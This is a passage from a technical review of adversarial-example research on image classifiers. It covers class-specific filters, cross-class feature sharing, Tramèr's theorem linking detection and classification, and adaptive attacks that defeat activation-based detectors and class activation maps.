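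Removing the assigned filters lowered the gated networks' accuracy by 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 12 on the animals and 19 on STL-10, but lowered the standard networks' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. By this measure, the gated networks rely more on particular filters for each class, even though their MIS is lower. Part of the difference arises because the filters in the standard networks were chosen at random.

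These results show that adding a gate isn't enough to get class-specific filters, though they don't prove that the original finding was wrong. Anyone who wants to use the gate for localisation or detection would have to measure class-specificity again for each new network.

### Suppressing filters during an attack

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) tried to correct how filters respond to adversarial pictures. They found that these pictures activate the filters more strongly and more uniformly than ordinary pictures do. An ordinary picture of a cat might activate a few filters strongly and the rest only weakly, while an adversarial one activates many filters to a similar degree.

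The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from new adversarial pictures generated throughout training. Bai and colleagues found that it corrects the strength of the activations but not their uniformity. They therefore added a small classifier inside the network that learns how important each filter is for each class. During training, the network multiplies each filter's map by its importance for the true class. At test time, it uses the filter's importance for the class the small classifier predicts.

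Bai and colleagues' method resembles Liang and colleagues' gate in that the class determines how much of each filter's output gets through. But the gate is used only during training, while the suppression continues at test time. This lets an attacker target the small classifier, because if it predicts the wrong class, the network will suppress the filters most important for recognising the correct one. Bai and colleagues designed their method to be combined with defences such as adversarial training, so any gain in robustness doesn't show what class-specific filters would do in an ordinary network.

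*CIFS* (2021) reports that in adversarially trained networks, the most active filters for a hard-to-attack class, such as "automobile", usually have the largest weights for that class. The match is less close for classes that are easier to attack. A close match doesn't require class-specific filters, because a filter that detects wheels can have a large weight for both cars and trucks.

### Features shared between classes

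Features like wheels may be what makes a network robust. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied why adversarially trained networks often become less robust when trained for too long. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its accuracy on attacked test pictures peaked at epoch 108 and then fell, while accuracy on attacked training pictures kept rising.

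To measure how much the classes share filters, Wei and colleagues break each class score into the contributions of the individual filters, $w_{ck} a_k$, and average these over the attacked test pictures of each class. They then calculate the cosine similarity between every two classes' lists of average contributions, replace negative similarities with zero, and add up the results. The total would be 0 if every class used its own filters. With ten classes, the maximum is 90, because the sum counts each pair twice.

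The table shows this total ("sharing") and the accuracy on attacked pictures for three training budgets.

| Budget in training | Sharing, epoch 10 | Sharing, most robust epoch | Sharing, last epoch | Accuracy, epoch 10 | Accuracy, most robust epoch | Accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
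| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

In every row, sharing peaks when robustness does, then drops by at least half. Wei and colleagues found the same drop on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and in a vision transformer. When they used a perturbation budget of only 2/255, both robustness and sharing hardly declined late in training.

They argue that a wheel filter helps to distinguish a car from eight of the other nine classes but also raises the "truck" score. Early in training, the filter helps more than it hurts. Later, the loss can fall further only if the network gives the car a lower truck probability, so it relies less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. Softer labels, which give some probability to similar classes, reduce this pressure. When these labels came from another network's predictions, feature sharing between classes and robustness stayed nearly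 the same until the end of training.

Class activation maps show how such a change might affect localisation. On an attacked picture of a car, the map from the most robust epoch covered much of the car, including a wheel, while the map from the last epoch covered only the roof. Wei and colleagues chose pictures that the network from the last epoch misclassified, so these examples may not be typical, but they are consistent with the concern that a class-specific filter won't respond to parts an object shares with objects of other classes.

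The evidence from real networks is mostly correlational. Sharing and robustness fall together, but many other things change late in training, including how well the network has memorised the training pictures. Sharing also can't be the only thing that affects robustness, because in the first row of the table, the network shared much less at the last epoch than at epoch 10 (9.0 against 16.7) yet was more robust (42.5% against 36.9%).

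Wei and colleagues also support their argument with a small mathematical model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one feature. When a feature is present, its value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Otherwise, it is zero. An attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the classes' own features and $w_2$ to the shared ones.

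For a picture of class 1, the feature it shares with class 3 helps to distinguish it from class 2. After the worst possible attack, the score for class 1 exceeds the score for class 2 by an average of

$$(w_1 + w_2)(\mu - 2\epsilon)$$

with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$. Take $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$. If the classifier uses only the classes' own features, class 1 beats class 2 with a probability of 66%. If it gives both kinds of feature the same weight, the probability rises to 71%, because the average advantage doubles while the noise grows by a factor of only 1.4. Wei and colleagues prove that the shared features always help in this sense, as long as $w_2$ is no larger than $w_1$ and $\epsilon$ is below $\mu/2$.

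Training may discard them all the same. The loss in the model depends on the strongest wrong class. Class 1's own feature counts equally against both rivals, but it takes one shared feature to beat class 2 and another to beat class 3, so the weaker of the two decides. The smaller of two such values averages $\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.72 in the example. The attack takes away $2\epsilon = 0.8$, so on average the shared features increase the loss and training sets their weight to zero. This happens whenever $\epsilon$ is above

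$$\epsilon_0 = \frac{\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{2}$$

which is 0.36 here.

But the proof that shared features help considers one rival class at a time, and a correct prediction requires the true class to outscore both rivals. In the example, the probability of this is 66% without the shared features and 57% with them, so it helps that training drops them. Under a weaker attack of $\epsilon = 0.25$, they raise the probability from 84% to 87%, and training keeps them. So at least in these two cases, training the model doesn't discard useful features. The claim that shared features make networks more robust therefore depends on the experiments with real networks.

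Leavitt and Morcos found that more selective filters helped against attacks, which seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' results, but the experiments differ. Leavitt and Morcos used ordinary training and possibly a very weak PGD attack, while Wei and colleagues studied networks trained against attacks that changed the pictures much more. Wei and colleagues also found much less feature sharing between classes with ordinary training than with adversarial training, although they measured one on clean pictures and the other on attacked pictures. A gate added to ordinary training may therefore have few shared features to remove, while a gate added to adversarial training would discourage the sharing that accompanied the best robustness in these experiments.

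## Tests against attackers who know the defence

Most detection experiments use attacks designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector has the harder task of finding a picture that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts.

Detection rates can fall sharply when the attacker knows the defence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested a detector that compares the prediction for a picture with the prediction for a smoothed copy and raises an alarm if the two differ. It caught 97% to 99% of the altered ImageNet pictures, but when the attacker accounted for the smoothing, it caught 17% in one test and 3% in another.

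A security claim is about people who want to get past the defence, so only an adaptive attack really tests it. A successful attack shows that the defence has failed, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that the defence works, because the attack may have been badly designed or hindered by gradient masking.

### A robust detector gives a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between detection and classification is smaller than it looks. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag an altered picture of a cat as altered, without identifying the cat.

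He treats the classifier and the detector as one system, which either gives a picture a class or rejects it. The system is robust on a picture $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and if it either correctly labels or rejects every altered picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. The distance can be any metric, such as the largest change to any pixel value.

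Suppose a system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on some share of pictures. Tramèr's theorem is that one can turn it into a classifier with no option to reject, which labels at least the same share of pictures correctly under every change of up to $\epsilon/2$. Given a picture $\hat{x}$, which someone may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the picture, return its label.
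2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker changes a picture $x$, on which the system is robust, to $\hat{x}$, with $d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \epsilon/2$. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

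If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the search can't come up empty. The original $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and the system accepts it. But the search may find some other accepted picture $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within $\epsilon$ of the original. The system must either reject or correctly label any picture that close, and it didn't reject $x'$, so it labelled $x'$ correctly.

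Suppose pictures are points on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and $\epsilon = 8$. The system accepts the cat at 0 and never accepts anything between −8 and 8 as a dog. If an attacker moves the cat to 4 and the system rejects it, the search covers everything from 0 to 8, which includes the original cat and no accepted dogs. If the attacker moves the cat to 5, the search covers 1 to 9, so it misses the original and might return a dog at 9. The guarantee therefore only holds for half the distance.

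Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The new classifier is far too slow to be practical. With a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take about nine levels, so the classifier would have to check about $9^{3072}$ pictures, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

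The converse of the theorem also holds, so one can turn a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ into a slow detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any picture that has a differently classified picture within $\epsilon/2$. It also rejects ordinary pictures near a class boundary, so it loses some accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### What published detectors implied

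Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published results were plausible. A system's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus the sum of the detector's published false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. The theorem then gives the accuracy of the implied classifier at half the distance, which one can compare with that of the best known classifiers.

For 12 of the 14 detectors examined, the claimed results implied a classifier more robust than any known one. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a length of 1.45, where the best real classifier had 30%. The claimed results for the Mahalanobis-distance detector, which Wang and colleagues later combined with class-specific subnetworks, implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% at 10/255, compared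 with 59% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 papers did not test against attackers who adapted to the defence, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

Liang and colleagues' detector isn't among the 14, but the same calculation applies to it. With the largest training set, the forest for the gated network had an error rate of 3.25% on PGD. If half the test inputs were adversarial, its false-alarm and miss rates add up to 6.5%. The classifier also mislabels about 8% of ordinary pictures. If these rates held for every attack of the same size, robust accuracy with the detector would be at least 85% at about 8/255, which implies that a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% when Tramèr wrote. The same calculation gives 84% for the standard network, so the high figure isn't specific to the gated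 one.

A 20-layer network and a random forest are very unlikely to contain such a breakthrough, whether the network's training is ordinary or gated. A stronger attack would probably get past both detectors. Liang and colleagues don't claim that their detector would withstand every attack, but without such a claim the error rates are weak evidence of security.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't prove that any of these detectors fail, because a very slow classifier may be more robust than the fast ones we know. Tramèr doubts this, because robust classifiers seem to lack training data rather than computing power, and his construction uses no extra data. But he has no proof, and considers a fast version of the construction implausible.

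The factor of two is also a real advantage for detection, as seen in certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee for each picture. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255, almost exactly as the theorem suggests.

The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey the triangle inequality and so isn't a metric. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to SentiNet, which is designed to detect patches.

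Robustness in the theorem depends on which pictures exist, whether or not an attacker can find them. A detector that isn't robust in this sense may still stop an attacker who lacks the model's weights or the time to search.

### Neurons for eyes and noses

The closest precedent for a detector based on class-specific filters is AmI, the face-recognition detector whose settings Ma and Ye examined. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) assumed that a face recogniser should rely on features people can see, such as eyes and noses, and that an adversarial picture works through neurons that don't correspond to such features.

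To find the neurons for noses, they replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed by no more than the median. Only neurons in both groups counted as nose neurons. They repeated this for ten photographs and for each eye and the mouth, and found fewer than 20 neurons per feature in any layer.

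The detector flagged 20% of ordinary pictures with the first test alone, 31% with the second alone, and 9.9% with both. Using both, it caught an average of 94% of adversarial pictures across seven kinds of attack.

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reported that AmI detected 0% of untargeted attacks, even with attacks not designed to evade it.

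Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, reproduced the 0% detection rate, then raised it to 100% on the same pictures by changing one setting. They chose the new value after seeing the attack and gave the attacker no chance to respond, so this isn't an adaptive test.

AmI's nose neurons seem to represent noses. In 97.5% to 98.5% of pictures, a small classifier that used only their activations could tell whether the face had a nose. But a neuron can have a clear meaning on ordinary photographs and still respond to tiny changes that look nothing like a nose. Similarly, a filter that responds only to cats in the training data can still respond to tiny changes that look nothing like a cat.

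### Class-specific filters and an informed attacker

A filter's pooled activation is computed from the pixels by weighted sums, cut-offs at zero and an average, so it is differentiable except at the cut-offs. An attacker with the network's weights can therefore calculate which small changes to the pixels raise or lower it. Training filters to be class-specific doesn't prevent this. It may make the attacker's goal clearer, since the stronger attack in the cat, dog and bird example only had to give six filters the activations of an ordinary dog.

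Using a random forest as the detector doesn't by itself protect against an attacker who knows the defence. Its trees compare activations with thresholds, so its output changes in steps and has no useful gradient. This gradient masking can stop attacks that rely on the forest's gradient, but the activations still have gradients. An attacker can use these to try to move enough activations to the ordinary side of their thresholds, and the forest would then classify the picture as ordinary.

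The better argument for Liang and colleagues' detector is that it uses every convolutional layer. An attacker would have to make many activations look ordinary at once while changing each pixel value by at most 0.031. Only a test could show whether this is possible, and Liang and colleagues report none. Their attacks, including the two black-box attacks in the appendix, targeted only the classifier. The AUROCs for class-specific subnetworks also come from standard attacks.

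Experiments with other activation-based detectors are not encouraging. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked several detectors for a ResNet-18, using full knowledge of each one. Their budget of 8/255 was almost the same as Liang and colleagues' 0.031. On CIFAR-10, a logistic regression on the network's activations had an AUROC of 3% and accepted 98% of the adversarial pictures. A simplified Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC below 1% and accepted all of them.

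An AUROC far below 50% means that the detector scored the adversarial pictures as more ordinary than real ordinary pictures. Reversing the detector's decisions wouldn't help, since an attacker who knew about the reversal would design pictures to get the opposite scores.

The results show that a budget of this size can be enough to make activations look normal. They don't show that Liang and colleagues' detector would fail, because these detectors used an ordinary network, and a random forest is harder to attack than a logistic regression.

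### Maps that mislead

An activation map might offer a second check on a network's prediction. If the network predicts "dog" and the map highlights the dog, the prediction looks trustworthy. Zhang and Wang's group found that ordinary attacks often made the maps look wrong, which seems to support using them as a check.

But the same group also altered pictures so that the prediction changed while the map stayed much the same. They tested four kinds of map, including CAM, on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-169. The networks put at least 96% of the altered pictures in the attacker's chosen class. For every kind of map, the average IoU between the new and original maps was above 0.5. On photographs of skin lesions, the averages were above 0.62. Zhang and colleagues think this is possible because a map describes only part of what determines the prediction.

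A small example shows how this can happen with CAM. Suppose the "cat" map for a clean picture is 8 in the top left cell and zero in the other three, so the score for "cat" is 2. After an attack, the "cat" map has 4 in the top left cell and the "truck" map has 12, so the scores are 1 and 3 and the network predicts "truck". Researchers usually scale a map to its own maximum before displaying it, so the "truck" map looks identical to the original "cat" map.

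The new map is accurate, because the evidence for "truck" does come from the top left, where the attacker changed the cat's pixels. A map shows where the network found its evidence, not whether the evidence is genuine, so a plausible map doesn't prove that a picture is unaltered. With class-specific filters, the map would show truck filters responding to the cat, but its shape would look just as normal.

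Maps can also fail to show where the evidence came from. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) studied patches that cover about 8% of a picture. Because the rest of the picture is unchanged, the patch must be the cause of the wrong prediction. Ordinary patches received 76% of the total brightness of the Grad-CAM map, but patches designed to keep the map from highlighting them received only 7%, slightly less than the roughly 8% they would receive from a uniform map.

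Subramanya and colleagues repeated the test on a network trained on object outlines to produce more accurate maps, and the share still fell, from 38% to 3%. This is a problem for any method that, like SentiNet, starts by looking for the brightest part of the map.

An attack can also change the map without changing the prediction. Subramanya and colleagues describe earlier work by Ghorbani and colleagues in which two pictures look alike and get the same label but have very different maps. They point out that the second map isn't necessarily wrong, because the alteration may have created stronger evidence for the same class elsewhere. Even so, someone who uses the map to locate the object will look in the wrong place.

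### Combining detection with adversarial training

One defence is to train the detector on attacks designed to evade it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the original classifier and add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train the verifier to recover the original labels of pictures altered to fool both networks. After training, the detector flags a picture if the verifier gives the classifier's prediction too low a probability.

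They also use class-specific activation patterns. For each class, they use mutual information to pick up to 256 activations that best separate real members of the class from adversarial pictures aimed at it. The altered training pictures have to imitate these "signatures", which is supposed to make them harder to recognise.

The table gives the results for attackers who know both networks. "Accepted" is the share of successful attacks that the detector failed to flag. The detector also flagged 5.1% to 5.6% of ordinary pictures.

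| Data | AUROC, $L_\infty$ attack | Accepted, $L_\infty$ attack | AUROC, $L_2$ attack | Accepted, $L_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 57.2% | 64.5% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 80.8% | 56.9% | 71.5% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 79.9% | 51.3% | 87.9% | 37.6% |

This is much better than the 97% to 100% that simpler detectors accepted under $L_\infty$ attacks, but more than half the attacks still get through. The results also pass Tramèr's check, because on CIFAR-10 they imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 30% at 4/255, well below what real classifiers achieve.

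The $L_2$ results probably depend on picture size. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74. The $L_2$ attack allowed changes of up to 3.0, far larger than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 pictures at full size have nine times as many values, so the same change has a length of 5.2, and a limit of 3.0 is comparatively strict.

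Nearly all of the benefit came from adversarial training. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 81.7% to 1.0% without it. The signatures made detection slightly worse. Removing them raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 79.1% to 83.2% and reduced the share of attacks accepted from 57% to 51%, though it also made the verifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the signatures only to make training examples, so this doesn't test them as a detection signal. This unfavourable result is still the most direct evidence here on using class-specific patterns against informed attackers.

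One can also add a separate detector to an adversarially trained classifier, as Yun and colleagues suggest for their detector. The classifier resists some attacks, and the detector may catch others. This may be awkward with class-specific filters, because adversarially trained networks were most robust when their classes shared more features.

### What the attacker is allowed to know

Assumptions about how much an attacker knows differ between recent detectors. The adaptive test in *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is the right assumption for a security claim, because the claim then doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

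Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, present a detector called TRAIT that uses copies of the network saved after each round of training. It measures how far each copy's output is from the finished network's prediction and looks for an unusual pattern over the course of training. The main tests assume a weaker attacker, who knows the finished network but doesn't have the saved copies. TRAIT caught more than 97% of adversarial inputs while rejecting 1% of ordinary ones, across pictures, text and audio.

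Gao and colleagues report that TRAIT also remains effective when they lift this restriction. If the same rates held for every attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% accuracy, Tramèr's theorem would imply that the system could be converted into a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 86% at 4/255, again above the 79% of the best classifier he compared. A result this strong needs to be tested with attacks from other research groups before anyone relies on it.

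A detector that an informed attacker can beat may still make attacks harder. In Subramanya and colleagues' experiment, ordinary patches produced the chosen class in almost every picture, but patches that also had to stay hidden from the map did so in only 78%. On two other networks, the hidden patches succeeded in 90% to 94% of pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one kind of map rarely fooled a very different kind, so they suggest using several kinds together. Combining maps gives only partial protection, because Subramanya and colleagues' patches were also much less visible on a second, untargeted kind of map, where the patches' share of the brightness fell from 80% to 32%.

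Evading simple activation-based detectors seems to add little difficulty for an attacker. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacks made the classifier output the attacker's chosen class for at least 96% of pictures in every test, and the simple detectors accepted nearly all of those pictures. These figures don't measure the attacker's computing time or the difficulty of getting the model's weights, which may be the larger obstacle in practice.
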